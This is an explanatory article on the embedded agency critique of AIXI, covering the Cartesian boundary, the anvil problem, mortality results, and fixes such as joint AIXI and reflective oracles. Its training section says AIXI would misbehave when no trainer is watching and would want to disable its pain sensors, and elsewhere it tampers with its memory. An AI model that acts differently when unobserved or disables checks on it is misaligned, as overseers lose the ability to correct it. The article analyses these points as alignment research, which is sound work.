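# The embedded agency critique of AIXI: Cartesian boundaries and the anvil problem

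## How AIXI separates the agent from its environment

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The agent considers every world that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler worlds more weight, and takes the action that would earn the most reward on average across them. Nobody can build AIXI because the calculation needs unlimited computing power. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called it a "gold standard" for practical programs to aim at.

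The embedded agency critique holds that AIXI is flawed as an ideal, even with unlimited computing power. A real agent is embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it acts on, it runs on that world's resources, and the world can damage or rebuild it. AIXI's definition places the agent outside the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this critique, as do MIRI colleagues including Rob Bensinger in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Nate Soares in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They think an unbuildable ideal still matters because people use its concepts to design and check real systems, so a gap in the ideal leaves a gap in what anyone can justify about those systems.

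### Actions, percepts and programs

AIXI and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. The reward defines the goal. In chess, for example, it might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over its lifetime, and it may use the whole history of actions and percepts to do so. Shane Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), remark that almost any game, problem or test fits this format with a little imagination.

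*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes actions on one shared tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on another, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, which the other cannot access.

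The agent does not know which environment it faces, so AIXI builds on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor receives a stream of bits and predicts the next one. It starts with all programs that could print such a stream and gives a program of length $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Whenever a bit arrives, the predictor discards the programs whose output differs from it. It then gives each possible next bit a probability equal to the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs printing that bit next.

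The predictor weights programs by length because the data alone don't determine what comes next. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule $2k$ gives 10 as the fifth number, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58. A program for the polynomial is longer, so it carries less weight, and the predictor assigns 10 a higher probability than 58. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the data come from any computable probability distribution, the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

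That guarantee holds only if the true source of the data is among the candidates. An agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments to which it assigns nonzero probability. For AIXI, this is roughly the set of all computable environments, which is as broad a class as anyone has found workable.

### The choice rule

AIXI extends Solomonoff's scheme by letting the programs read the agent's actions before they print percepts. Hutter gives its simplest form in one line:

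$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ the last cycle of the agent's lifetime.
- $a_k$ is the action in cycle $k$; $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the observation and the reward that come back.
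- $q$ is a program, that is, one candidate environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.
- $U$ is the reference machine, a universal Turing machine that runs $q$ on the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ and prints the percepts.
- $\max$ takes the value of the best available action, and $\arg\max$ returns the action itself.

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the percepts received so far and would go on to produce one particular future. The square bracket contains the reward received in that future. The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs cover the remaining cycles in order, maximising over the agent's actions and averaging over the percepts it might receive, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's. Random environments need no separate treatment because each is equivalent to a mixture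 of deterministic ones.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that only two environments are in play and that AIXI has one cycle to consider.

| Action | 2-bit environment pays (weight 1/4) | 5-bit environment pays (weight 1/32) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| right | 0 | 10 | 0.3125 |

The 5-bit environment has one eighth the weight of the other, but its reward is ten times as large, so AIXI goes right. (Dividing both totals by the combined weight of 9/32 gives the expected rewards, about 0.89 for left and 1.11 for right, without changing their order.) If AIXI then receives 0, that percept rules out the 5-bit environment, which would have given 10, and AIXI will go left in any further cycles.

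When AIXI plans for two cycles, it uses the nested maxima. Either first move reveals which environment is real, so AIXI can expect to choose correctly the second time. Starting with right is worth 1/4 × (0 + 1) + 1/32 × (10 + 10) = 0.875. Starting with left is worth 1/4 × (1 + 1) + 1/32 × (0 + 10) = 0.8125, so AIXI still goes right.

### Where the boundary runs

The critics attack the assumption behind the phrase "can count on choosing correctly". Each environment in the example takes "left" or "right" as input and returns a number. That number can be arbitrarily bad, and a richer environment could fill AIXI's camera with darkness forever. But neither program can alter the rule that picks the action, the memory that the rule reads, or the time that the rule takes. The two-cycle sum depends on this, because it is valid only if the same rule is still in place in the second cycle, undamaged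 and with a correct record of the first. A longer program could not alter the rule either, because a program $q$ contributes only a string of percepts to the equation.

The Cartesian boundary is this assumed separation between agent and environment, which only actions and percepts cross. It is named after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are distinct substances. Soares compares it to a wall with two slits, one for incoming sensations and one for outgoing motor signals.

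Hutter does not dispute the description. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and liken it to a person playing a video game. They say that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. The remaining dispute is over how much harm this assumption does and whether a modest repair would remove it. The next section discusses the best-known criticism, that AIXI might destroy its own hardware.

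The theory deliberately leaves out computing time. Hutter discusses an agent that receives a message encrypted with RSA, together with the public key. Recovering the message means factoring a very large number, which is hopelessly slow on ordinary computers. But the decryption function has a short description, so AIXI has very little to learn, and the task is easy under the theory. Hutter considers this separation of learning from computing time one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible.

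Soares devised a small game to show what this separation leaves out. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. One action takes a single prize. Another cracks the box open and takes all ten, but working out how to do it requires a very large computation, and the box contains a thermometer that destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward therefore depends on how much computation the agent did before it acted. No environment in Hutter's framework can implement this rule, because the environment receives only the agent's action, not the heat produced in choosing it. The game is artificial, but every physical computer gives off heat.

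### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

Claims that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent rest on a score that Legg and Hutter defined in *Universal Intelligence*:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment. $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The Legg-Hutter measure is an agent's average success over all the environments in $E$, with simpler ones given more weight, and AIXI has the highest possible score.

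Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that some other agent may do better than AIXI in a given environment, but none has a higher expected reward under these weights. No agent could do best in every environment. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the first action leads either to a reward of 1 forever or to 0 forever, with the good and bad actions swapped between the two. Whichever action an uninformed agent takes first, it will receive 0 forever in one of them.

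The score is limited evidence against the critics for two reasons. First, Legg and Hutter derived it from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI ranks first in large part because of how the score is defined. Second, the score only covers environments that interact with the agent through actions and percepts, so any weakness hidden by that boundary doesn't lower an agent's score.

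Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program must output an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl admits only programs for which it finds a proof, within a set length, that the estimate is never too high. In every cycle, it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. The computation time per cycle is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, which is about $10^{30}$ times $t$ for a limit of 100 bits. The initial search for proofs takes additional time.

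AIXItl is hopelessly impractical, but it makes the critique clearer because anything that ran it would be a physical object. *The Problem with AIXI* points out that this object's surroundings would affect it in ways that never show up in its percepts.

### Two other objections

The Cartesian objection is easy to confuse with the complaint that AIXI is uncomputable. No program can work out AIXI's choices exactly. At best, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, with no general way to tell when it has. Hutter finds this acceptable because the theory reduces the problem of AI to questions about computation, and the MIRI critics are willing to accept the idealisation. *The Problem with AIXI* instead locates the fault in the Cartesian assumption. AIXItl shows that the two problems are distinct, since it is computable but still Cartesian. They are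 related, however, because AIXI's uncomputability also keeps it out of its own hypothesis class, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains.

The other complaint is that AIXI's choices can depend heavily on the reference machine $U$, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Changing the machine hardly matters for Solomonoff induction, since it adds at most a fixed number of errors, but it can matter a great deal for an agent that acts. In the example above, if the second program were one bit longer, its weight would fall to 1/64 and the total for "right" to about 0.16, so AIXI would go left.

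In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that some choices of prior weights make AIXI follow a given computable policy, however foolish, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. These weights put nearly all the probability on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it departs. AIXI therefore finds departure too risky and never collects the evidence that would show the danger to be imaginary. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective", because an AIXI built on one universal Turing machine can score close to the minimum when the score uses another.

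This result may well be more damaging to AIXI's standing as a gold standard, and it has the advantage of being a theorem. But it concerns the weights that AIXI assigns to environments, which depend on the choice of $U$. Even the punishing environment in the proof acts on the agent only by sending it rewards of 0, and a perfect choice of $U$ would leave the boundary between agent and environment unchanged.

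## The anvil problem: would AIXI destroy its own hardware?

The anvil problem is the objection that AIXI, if it ran on a real machine, might destroy that machine because it cannot represent its choices as depending on hardware. *Anvil Problem*, a wiki page on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, traces the objection to a comment by Yudkowsky dated 15 March 2008. Yudkowsky claimed, without proof, that AIXI and AIXItl would both eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He reasoned that some hypothesis would predict a reward for doing so, and that neither agent could represent the possibility that an outside event might change how it computes.

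It also runs together three claims:

- AIXI cannot represent an end to its experience.
- AIXI cannot represent its choices as depending on hardware.
- AIXI may make a fatal mistake before it has learned better.

The evidence for each is quite different, but all three depend on what AIXI would expect to happen when the anvil lands.

### Why AIXI might expect to survive

In a later exchange, LessWrong commenters described a mechanism. Suppose a short program P computes the whole universe, including AIXI's computer. P alone is not one of AIXI's hypotheses, because a hypothesis has to read AIXI's actions and print its percepts. The shortest program that does this is presumably P plus some extra code. In each cycle, the extra code overrides the physics at the computer's output port with the action AIXI has chosen, then reads the next percept off the input port. Because the extra code uses only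 the ports, an action that crushed the processor but spared the ports would, under this hypothesis, leave AIXI acting and perceiving as before.

The opponent replied that overriding physics at a port is an exception to the laws of nature, which takes extra bits to specify. An AIXI that had studied enough physics, or enough similar machines, would find it simpler to suppose that its actions come from the ordinary workings of its computer. It would then expect the loss of the computer to stop its actions from affecting the world. The first commenter answered that a program which ignores AIXI's actions predicts the same reward for all of them, so it cannot affect which action AIXI chooses.

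That is correct, but there is a middle case, in which a program's output depends on AIXI's actions only while the processor works. One commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* pointed out that AIXI's hypothesis class contains such programs, and they make dropping the anvil look like a bad idea. AIXI's choice depends on how much weight they have compared with programs in which the processor's condition makes no difference.

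### The cost of predicting an ending

Bensinger's 2014 argument is about this weight. A program could reproduce everything AIXI has experienced and then halt, or go blank, when the anvil lands. It would need an extra instruction to do so, and nothing in AIXI's experience would support that instruction. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the program has $2^{-20}$ times the weight of an otherwise identical program that carries on, or about a millionth. Both programs have predicted the past equally well, so past data cannot change the ratio. Bensinger compares expecting an ending to expecting the word "pineapple" after the numbers 6, 4, 2.

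This argument removes most of AIXI's reason to avoid the anvil, but it does not give AIXI a reason to drop it. If AIXI could still earn 1,000 units of reward, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all would lower its expected reward by 0.001 units. If nothing else distinguished the two actions, even that would be enough to make AIXI leave the anvil alone. AIXI would drop it only if other programs raised the expected reward of doing so by more than 0.001 units. Some programs do predict a reward under the anvil, but they need extra bits, as do programs that predict a punishment there. Nobody has calculated the net effect, so Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI will eventually drop the anvil goes further than the argument supports.

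The 20 bits are also open to dispute. A program that simulates the robot's physics, down to the camera cable, needs no special instruction to predict a dead signal from a crushed camera. Another commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* argued that the extra bits are needed instead by a program in which AIXI's experience survives the anvil, since it must treat one lump of matter as exempt from physics. The reply was that every program in AIXI's class already treats that lump as special, because it is where the actions enter. Neither side wrote out the programs and counted their bits.

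### Training AIXI to be careful

If AIXI did not learn to avoid the anvil by itself, its builders might train it to. *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia suggests lowering the reward as AIXI begins to lift the anvil. Xia also suggests that engineers could make small, safe changes to the hardware until AIXI had a good model of its body. For example, they could hold a magnet to a fuse to slow the right arm. Xia expects these lessons to generalise, because an agent that has felt pain when approaching eight deadly things should predict the ninth quite well.

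Bensinger gives several reasons to doubt that punishments would train AIXI to avoid destroying itself. AIXI would learn only what its trainers consider deadly, which leaves out any danger they haven't thought of. It would learn to avoid small, brief punishments, but might accept one to find out whether there is a large reward at the foot of a cliff. To prevent that, the trainers would have to make it expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn, and avoiding that punishment might then determine everything it did. AIXI would also learn that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and would try the cliff edge when nobody was there.

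The point about the button applies to human trainers but not to pain sensors in the robot's body, which would lower the reward whether or not anyone was watching. However, AIXI would have a motive to disable the sensors.

Xia's other patches change what AIXI believes. One is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body dies. Bensinger replies that this false belief would affect AIXI's other predictions. If AIXI were willing to test the belief, it would learn that hell was just something the engineers once did to it. Another patch is to delete every hypothesis in which rewards continue after a sign of imminent death, but someone would have to list in advance all the camera images that count as such a sign.

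Xia also proposes adding a third symbol, DEATH, to the 0s and 1s that programs print, and removing any program that prints anything else after DEATH. This is easy to define, but Bensinger's point about extra bits applies again. AIXI would never strongly expect the new symbol because it would have seen only 0s and 1s.

### Endings in AIXI's own mathematics

AIXI's standard definition already allows for percepts to stop. Some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify and remove all of them, so they stay in the mixture, and AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. If AIXI gives 0.6 to one percept, 0.3 to another and nothing to the rest, 0.1 is missing. In the one-line equation for AIXI, a program that stops early under a course of action is left out of the sum for that course of action, so it contributes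 no reward there.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that an agent maximising expected reward treats this probability exactly like the chance of entering a state where its reward is 0 forever.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe an agent that chooses between two actions in each cycle. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The perilous action gives a reward of 2, but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. Rewards have weight 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing the perilous action has an expected value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,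 so the agent chooses the safe action.

Subtracting 3 from every reward reverses the choice. The safe policy now gives a reward of −2 per cycle and has a value of −2, while the perilous policy gives −1 per cycle for as long as it lasts and has a value of −1/3. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the choices of an agent whose probabilities sum to 1, but it matters here because the value of death stays fixed at 0. Martin and colleagues proved a general result for an agent that knows its true environment: it avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are all negative. They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, because an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so.

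AIXI does not know its environment, and Martin and colleagues' results for a learning agent are less reassuring. Suppose the true environment kills AIXI with probability 0.1 in every cycle. AIXI also considers a safe version of this environment, which sends the same percepts without the danger. Each cycle that AIXI survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous version, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. After 50 cycles the ratio has fallen to about 0.005 of its starting value. Only AIXI's death would favour the dangerous version, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the course it actually follows, tends to zero regardless of the true danger. It can still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

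The missing probability may also have nothing to do with death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and a program may stop producing output for reasons unrelated to the agent's destruction. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, which a cautious agent could handle by assuming the worst. When rewards are never negative and can be 0, each policy has the same value under either interpretation, so the agent behaves the same way.

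The claim that AIXI cannot represent an ending is therefore false. But Bensinger's point that AIXI may give endings too little weight still holds, and the theorem about agents that survive danger supports it.

### A risk for every learner

Three AIXI researchers commented anonymously on Bensinger's posts. One saw no real difference between receiving no more observations and seeing "black" forever with a fixed, possibly minimal, reward. AIXI can certainly represent the second case. It might still fail to learn that anvils are bad before it drops one, but the researcher said this is true of any learning agent, including humans, and has nothing to do with whether the agent knows its own algorithm. A parent commenting on *The Problem with AIXI* similarly said that only precautions and constant supervision had kept their children from maiming or killing themselves.

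Bensinger accepted that any agent needs suitable data, but he argued that AIXI starts from a bad prior that more data would not fix. A newborn might drop an anvil because it has never seen anyone get hurt, but it can later watch others die and conclude that it is mortal too. AIXI can watch the same deaths, but on Bensinger's account it cannot infer that it could die too. He conceded that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI did eventually form a concept of death.

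One commenter tested this by imagining an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places that share data. Whenever a machine breaks down, AIXI can no longer observe or act in that place. The commenter asked why AIXI would not infer that losing every machine would leave it unable to observe or act anywhere. Someone objected that AIXI might learn this without learning to care about it. But if losing machines never reduced its reward, even an agent that understood its embedding perfectly would have no reason to care. The example makes it hard to claim that no amount of data could teach AIXI to protect its hardware, although it assumes that AIXI can lose its hardware one piece at a time and keep learning.

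### Choices that depend on hardware

AIXI could make a fatal mistake, then, but this risk is not unique to it. The more distinctive claim is that AIXI cannot see its choices as the product of a machine. Hutter thinks this limitation is harmless. Cole Wyeth, his co-author, reports that Hutter has always insisted AIXI would not drop the anvil, since humans long believed in an immaterial soul and mostly managed well. In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Wyeth adds that, in Hutter's view, AIXI would watch its own movements through its camera and model its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

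Bensinger's dialogue answers this by comparing AIXI to human dualists, some of whom think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction frees it. An AIXI that had learned to avoid small injuries might reason the same way about the anvil. A commenter objected that people who believe in an afterlife still wear helmets and go to hospital.

Hutter compared AIXI to a person whose behaviour changes when surgeons put electrodes in their brain, which lets people infer that thinking is physical. Wyeth at first doubted the comparison, and the two disagreed for some time over whether AIXI could make the same discovery. They eventually found that they had different ideas of how AIXI should continue after an action it did not choose, which Wyeth calls action corruption. AIXI's definition leaves this open because its own rule never produces such a history.

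In an analysis from 2024, Wyeth compares two ways of filling the gap. Under the plain rule, AIXI takes the executed actions as its history and acts optimally from there. Under the recalculating rule, AIXI ignores the executed actions. It works out from its stored percepts what it would have chosen in each past cycle, and uses those choices as its history. The difference shows up when an electrode flips one of its actions:

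| Electrode | AIXI selects | Arm moves | History under the plain rule | History under the recalculating rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | left | left | "left" moved the arm left | "left" moved the arm left |
| on | left | right | "right" moved the arm right | "left" moved the arm right |

The plain history contains nothing odd. Wyeth compares this to a clumsy friend holding the game controller for a moment: AIXI learns nothing from it about the rules of the game. He thinks that an AIXI that uses this history may well have the anvil problem. In the recalculated history, the electrode visibly interferes with the link between choice and movement, so AIXI gives more weight to programs that include the interference.

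### What harmless tampering could teach

Wyeth proved a theorem about the recalculating rule. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\mu$ the environment, and $c$ the tampering, which gives the probability that each selected action turns into some other action. One can describe the tampering as damage to the agent, so that a corrupted policy $\pi_c$ acts on the ordinary environment. Or one can describe it as a feature of the world, so that the intact policy acts on a larger environment $\mu_c$, which alters actions as they arrive. The two descriptions give every sequence of percepts $e_{1:t}$ the same probability:

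$$P(e_{1:t} \mid \pi_c, \mu) = P(e_{1:t} \mid \pi, \mu_c)$$

If the tampering is computable, the larger environment is computable too and already belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. AIXI can then learn about brain damage as it learns about anything else. The anonymous researcher had made the same point informally, arguing that if choosing one action starts to have the effect of another after cycle 718, AIXI faces a different computable environment.

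The theorem does not cover anvils, and the rest of Wyeth's argument is informal. Engineers would first show AIXI plenty of data about the world and interfere with its processor in harmless ways. Because the interference follows the laws of physics, an AIXI that knows those laws needs few extra bits to describe it. The same physics suggests that a falling anvil would interfere permanently, perhaps leaving AIXI with a reward of 0 forever. AIXI would therefore leave the anvil alone because it had learned that certain physical events stop its choices from taking effect, even though it still could not represent those choices as coming from the processor.

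Nobody has proved that the right programs would gain enough weight for this to work. The argument also needs a very good approximation of AIXI, and an approximation might mistake its own past errors for tampering. Wyeth could not prove whether such an agent would seek more computing power as a result. The recalculating rule also relies on an accurate record of past percepts, so it offers no protection in Bensinger's case where AIXI tampers with its memory and forgets doing so.

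Another objection is that humans may avoid injury more because of pain than because they have correct beliefs about their bodies. A critic of Wyeth's argument pointed out that people who cannot feel pain do things much like dropping an anvil on their heads. Some blind themselves by poking an eye for a laugh, jump off roofs to impress friends, or walk on an injured foot until it needs amputation. This weakens Hutter's comparison, because pain may be what kept human dualists safe. It also weakens Bensinger's argument that humans' not dropping anvils on their own heads is a reason to expect that some better way of reasoning exists. Wyeth replied that building in pain signals would be wise, but he expects that a sufficiently intelligent agent with a single goal could manage without them if engineers kept it from harming itself while it learned.

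## Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI cannot consider a world that contains an AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class. This is a mathematical result, so both sides of the debate over whether AIXI would protect its hardware accept it.

### Harder to compute than its environments

The basic argument already applies to Solomonoff induction. Suppose a program could compute the Solomonoff predictor's probabilities. Another program could then run it and always print the bit to which the predictor assigned the lower probability. The predictor would keep failing on a computable sequence, which Solomonoff's convergence theorem rules out. So no program can compute the predictor.

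A program can still approximate the predictor's weights from below. It runs all the candidate programs side by side and adds each one's weight once that candidate has reproduced the data, so the total only rises towards the true value. AIXI's hypothesis class contains the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate in this way, including AIXI's own mixture of environments. A program can't approximate AIXI's choices this way, because AIXI has to compare totals. If "left" is ahead of "right" after a billion steps, a candidate that has not yet printed anything may still reverse the order. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, concludes from this that an environment containing another AIXI lies outside the class.

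AIXI therefore gives probability 0 to any environment that contains an AIXI. Learning from evidence multiplies probabilities, so no evidence can raise a 0. An AIXI that watched another AIXI for years could find programs that matched everything the other had done so far, but its predictions would not be guaranteed to converge.

The same problem arises for agents that a computer could run. Soares imagines a Solomonoff predictor that considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. To run them all, the predictor must itself run for more than $t$ steps per turn. Any world that contains it must do so too, so the predictor gives that world probability 0. A defender of AIXI could argue that 0 is the correct probability for a world containing AIXI, because if the universe is computable, it cannot contain one. That defense does not cover Soares's predictor, which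 a computable universe could contain.

Soares gives the example of AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI. AIXItl needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle, which for $l = 1000$ is more than $10^{300}$ times the limit $t$ it sets for each program it runs. Raising $t$ doesn't help, since AIXItl's own running time grows in proportion. The example is slightly inexact because these limits apply to programs that propose actions, not to possible worlds. Still, none of these programs has time to simulate AIXItl step by step, though one might predict its behaviour by a shortcut, much as a person can predict what a calculator will display without tracing its circuits.

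### Prediction from inside the world

Naturalized induction is the problem of defining good prediction for a reasoner that is computed by the world it predicts. Solomonoff had defined good prediction for a reasoner outside its world by choosing a set of environments, a score and a weighting. Soares asked in 2015 what should replace each of them:

- **Which worlds could a given algorithm find itself in?** Almost no Turing machines contain the algorithm, so it would be odd to test it on all of them. But nobody has a good definition of what it means for a machine to contain an algorithm. The set must also include the real world, whose physics may surprise us as it surprised Newton's successors.
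- **How should its learning be scored?** An embedded predictor could build itself new sensors, or make its surroundings more monotonous and thus easier to predict. It is unclear whether either should count as success. The world can also change the predictor's internals.
- **What prior should it start from?** Simple worlds should presumably get more weight, but that requires a measure of simplicity for whatever set of worlds answers the first question.

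Bensinger considered what beliefs such a reasoner would need. A physical theory describes things like particles and fields, while a robot's data are things like pixel values. To test the theory against the data, the robot also needs a belief about which physical states go with which pixel values, which Bensinger calls a bridge hypothesis. This belief can be wrong even if the physical theory is right. If someone rewires the camera, for example, the robot should revise the bridge hypothesis and keep its theory of light.

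AIXI instead has a fixed rule that a program's output must match the percepts exactly. The rule leaves some flexibility, because the extra code that connects a physics simulation to AIXI's ports serves as a bridge, and AIXI can learn which version predicts best. But this code covers only what passes through the ports. No program in the class can identify AIXI's deliberation with events in the processor, because every program receives AIXI's choices as input from outside.

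### Joint AIXI

The most direct fix is to make the agent predict its own actions as well. Wyeth and Hutter analysed such an agent, joint AIXI, in 2025. It applies Solomonoff induction to the whole record of actions and percepts, so a program that simulates the robot and its surroundings no longer needs the actions as input. Joint AIXI still picks the action with the highest expected reward, but it also treats that action as evidence. If it goes left, it gives more weight to programs that predicted this, which can change what it expects to see next.

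Joint AIXI is again harder to compute than its hypotheses, so it cannot represent the source of its actions. Wyeth and Hutter studied the effect in a simple environment where the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI has no difficulty here because a short program can copy the action. For joint AIXI, they proved that on some infinite sequences of actions the predictor never fully learns the rule, and its probability for the correct reward keeps dropping below a fixed level less than 1.

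However, the proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions. The harmful sequences are all uncomputable, and joint AIXI may never produce one when it picks its own actions. Nobody knows whether it would fail in that case.

Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale the predictor's probabilities at every step to make up for the probability lost to programs that stop printing. The predictor then eventually learns any deterministic environment that keeps sending percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

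### Reflective oracles

Another repair enlarges the hypothesis class until the agent fits inside it. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, such as whether a given program will ever halt. Giving AIXI's environments an ordinary oracle would not help, because AIXI would need a stronger oracle to reason about them and would be outside its class again.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this regress in 2015 with the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Asked whether program $T$ prints 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle answers yes if the probability is greater and no if it is less. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

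The freedom to randomise prevents a version of the liar paradox. Suppose $T$ queries the oracle on whether $T$ prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answered yes, $T$ would always print 0, and if it always answered no, $T$ would always print 1, so the answer would be false either way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, $T$ prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2. This is the one case in which the oracle may randomise, so its behaviour is consistent.

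Later in 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this device to define reflective AIXI, whose hypothesis class consists of environments that programs with access to the oracle can compute. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that the agent can make its choices with the same resources. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the value of an action lies between 0 and 1. The agent describes to the oracle a program that prints 1 with probability

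$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + V_{\text{left}} - V_{\text{right}}\right)$$

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. If going left is worth 0.7 and going right 0.6, the probability is 0.55, the oracle says yes, and the agent goes left. If the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because either action is optimal. This removes the obstacle that kept AIXI out of its own class, namely the need to compare two totals that no program can pin down. The agent is now a program with access to the oracle, and so is any computable world with such agents added to it.

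Game theorists had been looking for a class like this since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other in a repeated game. Each player needs a grain of truth, meaning that its prior gives non-zero probability to what the others actually do. The known examples were tiny. One comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in a given round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The class contains the policies that cooperate until some set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these policies is also in the class, so the class has a grain of truth. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out that the class loses this property if tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added.

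Their own class includes every computable policy and the agents that reason about the class. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied one. Leike and Taylor co-authored the correction.

A grain of truth guarantees good predictions along the course the agents actually take, but it doesn't guarantee good play. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein describe two reflective agents playing matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each agent's prior gives enough weight to the hypothesis that leaving a fixed sequence of moves brings zero reward forever, both can follow their sequences indefinitely, even when one could win far more often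 by switching. The prior causes this failure, as it does in Leike and Hutter's earlier result about AIXI. The agents avoid this failure if they explore more, for example by Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embedded agency. One reason is that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to a reflective oracle, although nobody can tell when a guess is close. That is a better result than anyone has proved for exact AIXI. But reflective AIXI keeps the Cartesian boundary. It can reason about a world that contains an exact copy of itself, yet it still treats its own actions as input to that world.

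### Agents that doubt their own future actions

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its later actions and chooses the best current action given that prediction. For this to work, its actual policy must be among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues assumed this without giving an example of a set of policies that meets the condition, but later work used reflective oracles to construct one. Self-AIXI still keeps separate beliefs about itself and its environment, and it does not use evidence about one to update its beliefs about the other.

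*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines reflective oracles with joint prediction of actions and percepts. To show why an agent should predict its own actions, Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor. AIXI plans its future actions but does not predict them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there.

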